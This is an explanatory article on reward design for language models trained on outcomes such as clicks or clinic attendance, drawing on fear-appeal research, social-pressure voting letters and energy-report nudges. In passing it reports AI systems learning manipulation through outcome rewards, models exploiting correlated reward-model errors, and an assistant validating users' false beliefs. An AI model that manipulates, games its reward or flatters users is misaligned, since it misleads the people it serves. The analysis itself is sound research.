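# Combining reward signals when effective outputs are objectionable

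## Outputs that work and that people reject

A developer can train a language model by giving each output a score, called a reward, and making high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward often reflects what people prefer to read, but it can also reflect what a text gets people to do, such as click an advertisement, vote, keep an appointment or change their minds. Some texts that get these results are still objectionable. A gruesome warning may bring more patients to a clinic but upset many readers, while an invented statistic may bring in even more patients and upset almost nobody. To get the results without such outputs, a developer needs at least one more signal and a rule for combining the signals when they conflict.

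### Training on a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the standard procedure into three steps. First, the developer takes a model that has learned to continue text and teaches it to answer requests. Second, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The fit usually assumes that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

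The number in this procedure need not stand for preference. An outcome reward is a score for what an output achieves, such as a sale, a vote, a click or a change of belief. (Lambert's "outcome reward model" is something different, a model that predicts whether an answer to a problem is correct.) In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used past advertisements from Meta, Facebook's owner, in which the advertiser had varied only the wording. They counted the wording with the higher click rate as the preferred one and fitted a reward model to those pairs. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, the group given a model trained against this reward model got click rates 6.7% higher than the group whose model only imitated curated advertisements.

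Clicks are a proxy here for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. But clicks don't measure how people feel about an advertisement. Someone who is disgusted by it and doesn't click counts the same as someone who scrolls past, and someone who clicks in alarm counts as a success.

Developers have two reasons to add signals. The first is that the measured outcome is only a proxy. Lambert describes over-optimization, in which training on a proxy improves the true objective for a while and then makes it worse, because the model has found outputs that score well for reasons unrelated to quality. The Meta team fixed a small problem of this kind by adding a length penalty, since their model tended to write advertisements that were too long. The second reason is that even a reward that counted exactly the purchases a company wants would leave out how the text brought them about.

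An advertising system at Baidu, the Chinese search company, illustrates both reasons. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for predicted conversions, meaning clicks that lead to a purchase or a similar step. They added rewards that fall when the text contains factual errors or makes exaggerated or misleading claims, so that the model would not gain conversions by sacrificing basic quality. They first formulated the task as maximising conversions while keeping quality and diversity above set minimums. That was hard to solve directly at scale, so they combined everything into one score, which they say softened the hard requirements. The deployed system raised conversions by 9.19% compared with the previous system.

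### Senders, recipients and manipulation

In each of these systems, the sender is the party whose goal the output serves, and the recipient is the person the sender hopes to influence. An objection signal measures how many recipients dislike an output, complain about it or would pay to avoid it. A norm signal scores whether an output breaks a stated rule, such as a ban on fabrication, regardless of how the recipient feels. Baidu's reward for factual correctness is a norm signal because it holds the text to a standard whether or not any reader complains.

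Many of the relevant norms concern manipulation, which is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning rather than by giving reasons and evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes it from related kinds of influence. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up when the recipient examines them. Coercion takes options away. A nudge alters behaviour by changing how choices are presented, without bans or significant payments. Deception, which the study treats as a special case of manipulation, deliberately causes a false belief. For example, a doctor who wants a patient to take a test could persuade him by explaining what it can detect, coerce him by withholding a prescription until he takes it, nudge him by booking it in advance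 and letting him cancel, or deceive him by making up a symptom.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Nagging and peer pressure are hard to explain on the first two accounts, because they usually happen openly and need not involve any false belief. The pressure account covers them but not someone who lies without applying pressure. Nudges are another disputed case. Some evidence suggests that patients accept an operation more readily when they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% death rate, and there is no consensus on whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating them.

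Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, which is an awkward question for trained models. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of four elements that a definition might use, alongside incentives, covertness and harm, and concludes that nobody can yet rule out AI systems learning to manipulate without their designers intending it. Training on an outcome reward is an obvious way this could happen, because the algorithm makes whatever text raised the outcome more likely, even if no one asked for fear or falsehood. For reward design, it therefore seems better to define manipulation by how the influence works and leave intent aside.

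Good results also don't settle whether an influence was acceptable. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm because it undercuts the person's own deliberation, but it causes outcome harm only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any people defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Few philosophers hold that it is wrong whatever the consequences. A common position is that manipulation is presumptively wrong but can sometimes be justified by something weightier, such as saving many lives. A developer who shares that position will penalize manipulation heavily, while one who rejects it may want to prohibit manipulation outright.

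### Three kinds of objection

The simplest objection is that the recipient finds a message upsetting, insulting or tiresome, and will say so if asked. Complaints, cancelled subscriptions and payments to avoid a message are all signs of this dislike, though people don't always report what they feel.

An output can also break a rule without the recipient noticing. Someone who reads a false figure in a letter from a clinic has little reason to doubt it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) observes that the most dangerous and effective manipulation works on people who do not fully realise how or why their judgment is shifting. Successful manipulation of this kind should draw few complaints, so a low objection rate is weak evidence that the output was acceptable. The norm signal is meant for these cases, but its reliability depends on the quality of the rule and of the check that applies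 it.

Some people would object only on reflection. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with an AI assistant, found users who had sent personal messages drafted by the assistant and regretted it afterwards, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". These users were senders, but recipients can also approve of a message at first and object to it later. The analysis also found users who had acted on false beliefs that the assistant had validated, for instance by ending relationships or moving house, and most of them went on believing. It could detect regret only if the user voiced it in the same conversation, so it surely missed some.

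Both signals can miss objections of this kind, because the person has no complaint when the developer collects complaints, and there may be no rule against what happened. To measure these objections, a developer would have to ask people again later, or explain how a message worked on them and then ask. Later answers may also be more favorable, since some people who hated a warning at first may be glad of it in a year.

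### Four messages from a clinic

This example and its figures are invented. A clinic (the sender) trains a model to write reminders to patients (the recipients) about a screening test, which looks for disease in people without symptoms. The outcome reward is attendance, the objection signal is the share of patients who object, and the clinic's one norm is a ban on made-up facts. The model produces four messages.

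| Message | Content | Attendance | Objections | Breaks the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain reminder | 30% | 2% | No |
| B | Informative, with concrete steps for attending | 36% | 4% | No |
| C | Graphic but true | 42% | 30% | No |
| D | Contains an invented statistic | 45% | 6% | Yes |

Moving from A to B leads six more patients in every hundred to attend, and only two more to object. C and D are the hard cases, for different reasons.

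Message C is a fear appeal, a message that depicts a threat to persuade people to take a recommended action. Psychologists have tested real fear appeals for decades. Everything in the message is true, and the patients know what they have read. Per hundred patients, it brings in six more than B and draws 26 more objections. The totals do not show whether the people who objected also attended. All 30 could be among the 42 who attended, in which case the message helped people who resented it. It is also possible that none of them attended and the message distressed them without any benefit.

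It is also unclear whether C manipulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking "not obviously manipulative", even when they impart no new information. But its list of tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation includes directing someone's attention to a thing they fear and heightening the fear. One account it discusses counts an emotion as faulty when it does not suit the situation. On that account, C is manipulative if the fear it arouses is out of proportion to the disease, and acceptable otherwise. Even if this question were settled, the clinic would still have to decide how much distress to accept for a given number of extra visits.

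Message D has higher attendance than C and far fewer objections, so a clinic that tracked only those two signals would never prefer C, however much weight it gave to complaints. D also appears to compare well with B, gaining nine patients in every hundred for two extra objections. But D's objection rate is only 6% because few patients notice that its statistic is invented, so the rate doesn't show how many would object if they knew. For C, the clinic has measured both attendance and objections accurately and has to judge the trade-off between them. To assess D, it needs to check the statistic against a source, because neither signal shows whether the statistic is true.

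### Why averaging does not resolve the conflict

Some of the disagreement between signals is noise, which more data or more judges would average away. If the clinic sent B and C to 100 patients each, the standard error of the difference in attendance would be about 7 percentage points, larger than the true difference of 6. With 10,000 patients each, it would fall to about 0.7 points. But the larger trial would also confirm that C's objection rate is 26 points higher than B's. Better measurement makes this conflict clearer because the two signals accurately measure different things.

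Message D raises another difficulty. Suppose the clinic replaced its complaint records with the average score from a panel of reward models that each rate how good a reminder is. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that such panels reduce the exploitation of reward errors but do not eliminate it, because the models can share the same mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version of this for a developer who draws reward models independently from one source and trains on their average. The result approaches what training on that source's expected score would give, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models. If the expected score is biased, adding more models does not remove the bias.

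Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can remove. Let J judges each make errors of variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between any two judges' errors. The variance of the averaged error is then

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging ten judges with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to 10% of a single judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten judges leave 55% of it and a thousand still leave 50%. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates makes this worse, because it partly selects for errors that raise the score. An upper limit on how far the average overrates the winning candidate, apart from any constant offset, grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises this limit by a factor of about 1.7.

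They also prove that the judges' scores alone are not enough to detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates D by the same amount, the scores are identical to those that accurate judges would give a message that really was that good. The judges agree in both cases, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence or an added assumption about how the errors arise.

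A developer who has such evidence must still decide how to weigh it against attendance, and there are three main ways to do this. A weighted sum multiplies each signal by a fixed weight and adds the results, while a closely related method, the constraint, maximises one signal and keeps another within a limit. Lexicographic priority ranks the signals and uses a lower one only to choose between options that tie on every higher one. Latent-variable aggregation treats the signals as noisy evidence of one unobserved value, such as whether a message is good for the patient, and scores each output by the probability of that value given the evidence.

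## Experiments with frightening and shocking messages

Psychologists have tested fear appeals like the clinic's graphic message C since the 1950s. On average, these messages move people modestly in the intended direction. Most experiments measured what people thought or intended, and far fewer measured what they did. Even fewer experiments also recorded whether recipients disliked the message, and their results conflict.

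### The average effect

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. It included experiments that showed one group a message designed to frighten, gave a comparison group a milder message, a neutral one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Of 430 candidate papers, 127 met these conditions and reported usable statistics. They covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people, with an average age of about 23.

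The team expressed each result as d, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The average d was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group exposed to more fear would outscore a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the added fear had no effect.

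This average compares more frightening messages with less frightening ones. Where an experiment had several comparison groups, the team used the one with the least frightening content. But many papers didn't print their messages, so a "neutral" text may have been mildly threatening. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, raise the possibility that researchers also make the frightening message more persuasive in other ways, perhaps unintentionally, in which case part of the effect would come from better writing.

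The clinic can convert the effect size of 0.29 into an attendance rate. Tannenbaum and colleagues convert odds ratios to d by dividing the logarithm of the ratio by 1.81. Reversing this conversion shows that an effect of 0.29 multiplies the odds of attending by e^(0.29 × 1.81), or about 1.69. A patient with a 30% chance of attending has odds of 0.43, which become 0.72, a 42% chance. This is also C's attendance rate. C therefore performs about as well as an average fear appeal would if fear appeals affected attendance as much as they affect the pooled mix of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, though that assumption is probably too generous.

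Fear appeals increased fear much more than persuasion, so a sender can be more confident of frightening people than of persuading them. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they felt, the average d was 1.00. Someone can be frightened by a warning and glad of it, so being frightened by a message isn't the same as objecting to it.

### What makes a frightening message work better

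The results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the team looked for features associated with larger effects. One was an efficacy statement, which tells recipients that the recommended action works (response efficacy) or that they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

| Feature of the experiment | Average d with the feature | Average d in the contrasting group |
|---|---|---|
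| Message includes an efficacy statement (or has none) | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Message recommends a one-time action (or a repeated one) | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Message stresses both the severity of the harm and the recipient's own risk (or neither) | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Message uses pictures or video (or text) | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The confidence intervals for pictures and text overlap, so that difference may be due to chance. The other differences are clearer, but each row compares different experiments, which may also differ in topic, audience or quality. Taken at face value, these differences suit the clinic, which wants patients to keep a single appointment and can easily explain why the test is worth taking.

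More fear did not reliably help. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared high with moderate fear in the 21 samples where researchers had used at least three levels. The difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. They conclude that fear beyond a moderate level adds nothing and does no harm, but ask for more research to confirm this. The interval is too wide to support even this tentative conclusion. If a moderate version of message C brought in 42% of patients, the full-strength version could bring in anywhere from about 28% to 53%, by the same conversion. Bigsby and Albarracín also point to newer experiments that followed individuals through several levels of fear, in which persuasion rose and then fell. The clinic therefore has a good reason to try a milder C, which might bring in as many patients and upset fewer.

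Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis covered intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. It included 158 comparisons from 84 papers, with 19,736 people, and found an average effect of 0.31. This is only partly independent confirmation, because many of the same experiments appear in both analyses. Its main contribution is to separate the two kinds of efficacy statement. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended action works, and 0.18 without one. Telling people they were able to act made no detectable difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without).

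A smaller analysis used 19 comparisons from experiments that had varied fear and efficacy together. Adding response efficacy alone to a frightening message raised intentions and behaviour by 0.73, and adding both response efficacy and self-efficacy raised them by 0.81, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only one of the 84 papers had varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy, so this evidence does not yet justify dropping the practical advice from a reminder.

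### Threat, efficacy and defensive reactions

The usual explanation for the role of efficacy is the extended parallel process model, which *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* (2019) describes. In this model, the recipient first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If both seem high enough, the recipient judges whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. Recipients who believe both try to reduce the danger, for instance by no longer texting at the wheel. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear, for instance by persuading themselves that they can text and drive safely.

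Two patients could therefore be equally frightened by message C and respond in opposite ways. One can take a morning off and believes early treatment works, so she books the test. The other thinks nothing can be done about the disease, so he throws the letter away and tells himself his family never gets it.

Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, list four such defences: avoiding the message, denying it, suppressing thoughts about it, and reappraising the threat to make it seem smaller. Someone who reappraises might agree that smoking is risky but add that doctors will find a cure. *Appeal to fear in health care* (2017) cites another reaction, aggression towards whoever sent the message, which Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953.

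Of these reactions, only aggression is likely to produce a complaint. A patient who throws away the letter or decides it exaggerates will probably say nothing to the clinic, and will appear in its data only as someone who did not attend. The objection signal would therefore miss many of the people C put off.

The model is plausible, but tests of it have given mixed results. Moussaoui and colleagues made three versions of an online health course from the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. One contained only threats, one gave advice on coping after the threats, and one gave the same advice before them. Among 230 people in Mexico and Chile, the versions produced no significant differences in perceived threat, perceived efficacy, defensive reactions or intention to change. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one. As the model predicts,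 people who suppressed thoughts of the threat had weaker intentions to change. However, the model does not predict another of the findings, that people who felt more able to act also showed more denial.

### Can fear backfire?

A group of Dutch psychologists that includes Kok, Peters and Ruiter has argued for years that threats change behaviour only when people feel able to act, and otherwise have no effect or make matters worse. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) reanalysed the evidence under much stricter rules, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Six experiments qualified. According to the summary in *Reactions to threatening health messages* (ten Hoor, Peters and colleagues, 2012), threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. When efficacy was low, the estimated effect was negative but fell just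 short of statistical significance.

Kok and colleagues restated the case against fear appeals in 2018 and applied it to smoking. According to Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, their two main premises were that no convincing experiment had shown fear appeals working on people who doubted their ability to change, and that smokers doubt their ability to quit. If both are true, frightening pictures on cigarette packets are a poor way to help smokers.

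Tannenbaum and colleagues had reached almost the opposite conclusion. In their meta-analysis, fear appeals without efficacy statements still had a positive effect of 0.21, and no category of message, behaviour or audience showed a statistically significant backfire. But the two sides were partly measuring different things. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement, while the critics' claim is about whether the recipient feels able to act. Many people feel able to book a vaccination without being told they can. The average effect of messages without efficacy statements could therefore be 0.21 even if they had no effect, or a harmful one, on people who feel helpless.

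Some experiments in the same meta-analysis fit the critics' view better than its average does. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 experiment with smokers, the stronger threat changed intentions to quit by −0.01 without an efficacy statement and by 0.81 with one. Each condition had more than 270 people. Smalec and Klingle (2000) urged people with bulimia to seek help. The effect was 1.40 when the message said asking for help would be easy and −0.60 when it said asking would be hard. Each comparison had only 22 people, so the negative effect could be due to chance.

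Seven commentaries were published alongside the 2018 article. Peters, Ruiter and colleagues (2018) replied in *Towards consensus on fear appeals* that the two camps agreed on more than it seemed. All accepted that threats have small effects at best on people who feel unable to act, unless something also raises their confidence. Brewer, Hall and Noar, who had defended pictorial warnings on cigarette packets, agreed that the warnings would probably work better with a message about how to quit. The camps still disagreed about whether a threat without that confidence merely fails or backfires. The evidence that it fails is fairly good, but the evidence that it backfires comes mostly from small experiments and isn't strong enough to treat backfiring as the normal result.

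Even occasional backfiring would matter to the clinic, because its outcome reward is an average and can rise while some patients do worse. Suppose that three quarters of its patients feel able to act, and that message C raises their attendance from 30% to 50%. The other quarter feel helpless, and their attendance falls from 30% to 18%. Overall attendance still rises from 30% to 42%, so training would reinforce C. The patients driven away might be the ones who most need the test. Ten Hoor and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which the people at greatest risk paid the least attention to threatening messages.

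### Graphic warnings and shock advertising

In the 2015 meta-analysis, fear appeals about smoking had an average effect of 0.26 across 40 samples. One of the experiments, by Stark and colleagues (2008), tested a graphic warning label in advertisements for products sold as alternatives to ordinary cigarettes. The effects on attitudes and intentions ranged from 0.24 for lozenges to 0.42 for reduced-exposure cigarettes, with 90 people in each comparison. These figures are close to the average for fear appeals in general, but they don't measure how many viewers resented the label.

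Ten Hoor and colleagues describe two experiments in which Brown and colleagues asked recipients to judge the messages. Smokers read a booklet with either distressing pictures, such as a gangrenous foot and a cancer cut from a jaw, or milder ones, such as cigarettes arranged as a raised middle finger. Ten Hoor and colleagues report that the smokers who saw the distressing pictures judged the booklet more harshly and rated their own risk as lower. In a similar experiment with drinkers, the defensive reaction was significant only among those who had more alcohol problems and a stronger tendency towards denial. The smoking result needs some caution, because the averages that ten Hoor and colleagues print don't match their description. In those averages, the distressing booklet has the better evaluation, and its effect on perceived risk is positive in one place and negative in another.

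A warning that people dislike may still work. Cho and colleagues measured smokers' reactance to cigarette labels in four countries, meaning their resistance to a message that seems to push or control them. Moussaoui and colleagues report that the smokers who reacted more strongly against the labels were slightly more likely to try to quit. This was a correlation, so it can't show that annoyance helped. Perhaps smokers who already felt guilty were both more annoyed and more ready to stop. But the result is evidence against treating every objection as a sign that the message had no effect.

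Road-safety campaigns show the opposite problem, frightening people with little visible benefit. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, pooled 13 experiments and found that threatening messages made people much more afraid, with a correlation of 0.64 between seeing one and reporting fear. For driving safety, however, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average persuasive effect of only 0.11, with an interval that included zero. In one experiment in their collection, Thornton and colleagues (2000) tested anti-speeding advertisements on 112 people, and the more frightening version shifted intentions in the wrong direction by 0.65.

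People are also poor at predicting these results. Ten Hoor and colleagues showed the smoking or drinking booklets to 93 students and asked how the people in Brown's experiments had responded. The students expected the distressing versions to seem more effective, by about half a standard deviation for smoking and a full one for alcohol. The researchers then explained the defensive reactions and why they occur. A week later, the students' predictions about booklets on the other topic were no better. A developer who lacked attendance data and asked raters to guess which reminder would work best could train the model on this mistaken intuition.

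### Which outcome, and when

Whether a fear appeal counts as effective depends a good deal on what the researcher measures. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 experimental studies. Of the 13 that measured attitudes to vaccination, nine found a significant effect, though at least one found that fear made attitudes worse. Of the 38 that measured intentions to get vaccinated, 18 found a significant increase, and four found a negligible effect or a decrease. Only one study, by Sato and Takasaki, measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in uptake.

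Counting significant results is crude, because a small study can miss a real effect. The review also includes many messages that only described what people would lose by skipping a vaccine, which need not frighten anyone. And a single null result on uptake can't show that fear never gets people vaccinated. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the effect weakens at each step from attitude to intention to action.

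Some studies in the review also recorded reactions to the message itself. In one, fear appeals worsened people's attitudes towards a message about COVID-19 vaccination. In another, they made people less likely to share pro-vaccination posts on social media and strengthened some readers' opposition to vaccines. A sender who measured only direct recipients' intentions would miss the drop in sharing.

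The clinic's choice could reverse because people don't always do what they intend. Limbu and Huhmann cite a meta-analysis that puts the correlation between intention and behaviour at 0.46. Suppose that message C raises the intention to attend by 0.29, that it affects attendance only through intention, and that the correlation reflects the strength of that link. Its effect on attendance would then be 0.29 × 0.46, or about 0.13, enough to raise attendance from 30% to 35% instead of 42%. Message B gets 36% with far fewer objections, so under these assumptions it would be better on both attendance and objections. A developer who rewarded stated intentions could easily choose C by mistake.

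How long the effects last is also uncertain. In the 2015 meta-analysis, about 80% of the samples were measured on the same day as the message, and only 27 were measured more than two weeks later. The later measurements showed no clear decline, but they came from different experiments, so they can't establish whether the same people's reactions faded. This matters for screening because a patient may read the letter weeks before the appointment.

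Repetition may also weaken fear appeals. Limbu and Huhmann found that fear appeals seemed to work somewhat better on students than on other adults, though the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that older people may have seen so many that the effect has worn off, as researchers have found with anti-speeding messages. If so, a clinic that trained its model on responses to a first frightening letter would overestimate the effect of later ones.

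## Field experiments with social pressure and nudges

Most fear-appeal experiments measured attitudes or intentions, and few asked whether recipients objected to the message. Political scientists and economists have come closer to measuring both a message's effect and people's objections to it. They sent letters to thousands of households and used voting records or meter readings to find out what people then did. In a few cases, they also counted complaints or estimated a monetary value for recipients' dislike of the letters.

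### Four letters to Michigan voters

Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, randomly assigned 180,002 households to five groups before Michigan's August 2006 primary. About 100,000 households received nothing, and about 20,000 received each of four letters. Every letter urged people to do their civic duty and vote, but with different amounts of pressure.

| Letter | What it contained besides the appeal to vote | Turnout |
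|---|---|---|
| No letter | – | 29.7% |
| Civic Duty | A reminder of the recipient's rights and responsibilities as a citizen | 31.5% |
| Hawthorne | A notice that researchers were studying the recipient's turnout through public records, with a promise not to disclose it | 32.2% |
| Self | A chart of who in the household had voted in two recent elections, and notice of an updated chart after this one | 34.5% |
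| Neighbors | The same chart with the neighbours' records added, so that each household could expect its neighbours to see its own | 37.8% |

The Neighbors letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points. Each extra vote cost $1.93 in printing and postage, compared with roughly $20 for door-to-door canvassing. According to *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary of the experiment by the research centre J-PAL, households that received this letter still voted at higher rates in the August 2008 primary, but not in that November's presidential election.

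Many recipients phoned the number on the Neighbors letter and demanded that the sender take them off its mailing list. Gerber and colleagues wrote that they were "not advocates of shaming tactics" but expected campaigns to adopt them because they were so cheap. Nobody counted the calls, so we have a precise estimate of the letter's effect on turnout but don't know what share of recipients objected.

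A model rewarded only for turnout would learn to write the Neighbors letter. The clinic's ban on made-up facts wouldn't prevent this, because the voting records were true and already public. If the letter counts as manipulative, it does so under the account that treats manipulation as pressure, because it openly threatens people with their neighbours' disapproval.

### Backlash against the sender

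Candidates have more to lose from angry recipients than researchers do. In October 2010 Mike Lee, a Republican running for the US Senate in Utah, sent Republican voters their neighbours' turnout records. Critics accused him of violating voters' privacy, according to Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes on political science. Ted Cruz's campaign later sent a "voting violation" mailer that compared recipients' turnout with their neighbours'. Campaigns & Elections' *Aggressive Use of Social Pressure?* reported that the mailer brought bad press and rebukes from public officials and rival campaigns.

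Richard Matland and Gregg Murray studied this reaction by giving 580 people in Lubbock County, Texas, a description of an invented Senate candidate and a postcard showing a hypothetical record of the participant's own voting. Dolan (2013) reports in *Using social pressure to drive voter turnout often backfires* that the postcard made people angrier, more fearful and more inclined to complain to the campaign. It also lowered their stated support for the candidate and made them more willing to vote against him. Support fell most among people who shared the candidate's party, the voters a campaign most wants to bring out. A reward based on turnout would not reflect this loss, because public records show whether someone voted but not for whom.

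The participants also said the postcard had not motivated them to vote, although similar letters had clearly increased turnout in Michigan. An imaginary voting record may put little pressure on people. People may also be unable or unwilling to admit that pressure works on them. Either way, their reports of anger are probably more reliable than their predictions about how they would vote.

Christopher Mann tried to keep the letters' effect on turnout while making them less offensive. In an experiment on 78,179 women before Kentucky's 2007 election for governor, he compared near-copies of the Self and Hawthorne letters with two gentler versions, one offering help and the other enclosing a survey. All four letters raised turnout by 1.9 to 2.2 percentage points, according to Wikisum, with no meaningful difference between the harsh and gentle letters.

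This result is encouraging but limited. Mann did not test a Neighbors letter, and his Self letter had less than half the effect of the Michigan original, so there was less effect for the gentler version to reduce. Turnout figures also don't measure whether the gentler letters upset fewer people. The organisation that sent the survey did not keep the answers, because the survey's only purpose was to disguise the social pressure. If such a letter draws fewer complaints, that may be because fewer recipients realise they are being pressured.

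*Social Pressure and Voting* (Rogers, Green and colleagues, 2017) did count complaints. In June 2012 Wisconsin held a fiercely contested vote on whether to remove its Republican governor, Scott Walker. A progressive group selected 664,020 likely supporters of his opponent and sent 95% of them a version of the Neighbors letter. The letters raised turnout by only 1.0 percentage point, from a base of about 65%. One reason is that 42% of those selected already had a better than 90% chance of voting. Among those with a 40% to 60% chance, the letters raised turnout by 3.6 points. The wording also differed slightly from Michigan's and no longer promised an updated chart.

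The group received 2,162 complaints, about one for every 300 households. It gained about one vote for every 95 letters, or roughly three votes per complaint. That ratio understates the harm to the group, because the complaints overwhelmed its staff and most of the press coverage was critical.

Each of the four versions of the letter had its own email address, so the responses to each can be compared. The plainest version, also the closest to the Michigan original, drew 260 emails. Adding a request to call or visit neighbours and urge them to vote raised the number to 457. A version that blamed Walker's earlier victory on people who stayed home drew 388 emails, or 419 with the same request added. Each version went to about 158,000 people, so the difference between 260 and 457 is far too large to be chance.

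Yet Rogers and colleagues could not distinguish the four versions' effects on turnout. A sender that also counted complaints could have avoided many of them with little or no loss of votes, but one that recorded only turnout would have had no reason to choose the plainest letter. Some votes might still have been lost, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences between versions smaller than about half a point, which is half of the whole effect.

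### What households would pay to avoid a letter

People complain only if they are annoyed enough to write, so a complaint rate is a poor measure of milder dislike and doesn't count recipients who were glad of the message. Allcott and Kessler (2016) measured both reactions in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, a study of home energy reports. These letters compare a household's energy use with that of about 100 nearby homes of similar size, award smiley faces for low use, and give advice on saving energy. By 2015, utilities were sending them regularly to 15 million households.

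A gas company in upstate New York sent up to four reports over one winter to a randomly chosen half of 19,929 households. It then asked the recipients to make seven choices between a cheque alone and a cheque plus four more reports. Someone who chose $9 and the reports over $10 alone was giving up $1 to receive them, while someone who chose $9 alone over $10 and the reports was giving up $1 to avoid them.

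Allcott and Kessler varied the amounts to place each household in one of eight ranges, from −$9 or less to $9 or more. The company then picked one of the household's seven choices at random and carried it out. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, which they lack when a survey only asks whether they approve of a nudge.

The average household valued another year of reports at about $2.80, according to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*. One in five valued them at $9 or more, but 34% would have refused them even for free, including some who would have paid to avoid them. In the 2016 analysis, about 6% would have paid at least $9 to stop them.

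The company's records showed that only 16 of the nearly 10,000 households receiving reports had asked to stop. About a quarter of recipients answered the survey, so the true share who placed a negative value on the reports could differ from 34%. Even so, a developer who used cancellations as the objection signal would have estimated the objection rate at under 0.2% and missed nearly all the objections.

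Evaluations of such programmes usually compare the cost of sending the reports with the value of the energy saved. They leave out what recipients give up to save it, such as money for insulation, time, a warm house, or peace of mind. Allcott and Kessler inferred these losses from what households would pay for the reports. If a household expects the reports to cut its bills by $5 but would pay only $3 for them, the other $2 must reflect the expense, effort or unpleasantness of receiving and acting on them.

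In the final figures, these hidden costs averaged about $2.10 per household, and the programme's net benefit was $0.77. Without the hidden costs, the benefit would have seemed to be $2.87, or 3.7 times as large. The 2016 draft put the overstatement at a factor of six, so its exact size depends on the analysis. Allcott and Kessler (2019) estimated that ignoring these costs across all such programmes might overstate the benefits by $620 million. They also estimated that sending reports only to the households likely to gain most would double the benefit.

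The neighbour comparison seems to be part of what people disliked. According to J-PAL, reminding households at the start of some surveys that the reports compare them with their neighbours lowered the average value by $0.69. Heavy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel pressured or guilty. But when Allcott and Kessler asked by phone, 49% of respondents said they would like the reports less without the comparison, and only 11% said they would like them more. Removing it for everyone would therefore have helped a minority but deprived a larger group of something they enjoyed or found useful.

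Guilt was also a poor sign that people objected to the reports. Those who said the reports made them feel guilty tended to value the reports slightly more, apparently because they expected to save more money. A developer who trained a classifier to detect guilt and counted every case as an objection would have misread these households.

### Pride and shame at a gym

Energy reports are private, while the Neighbors letter threatens exposure. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2019) measured what exposure itself is worth to people. They worked in North Carolina with the YMCA, a charity that runs gyms. For one month, a donor gave the local branch $2 for every visit by a member who had joined the scheme. Half of the members in the main comparison knew that everyone in their group would later receive an email listing each person's name, visits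 and donations. Expecting this email raised attendance by 17%, from about seven visits to just over eight.

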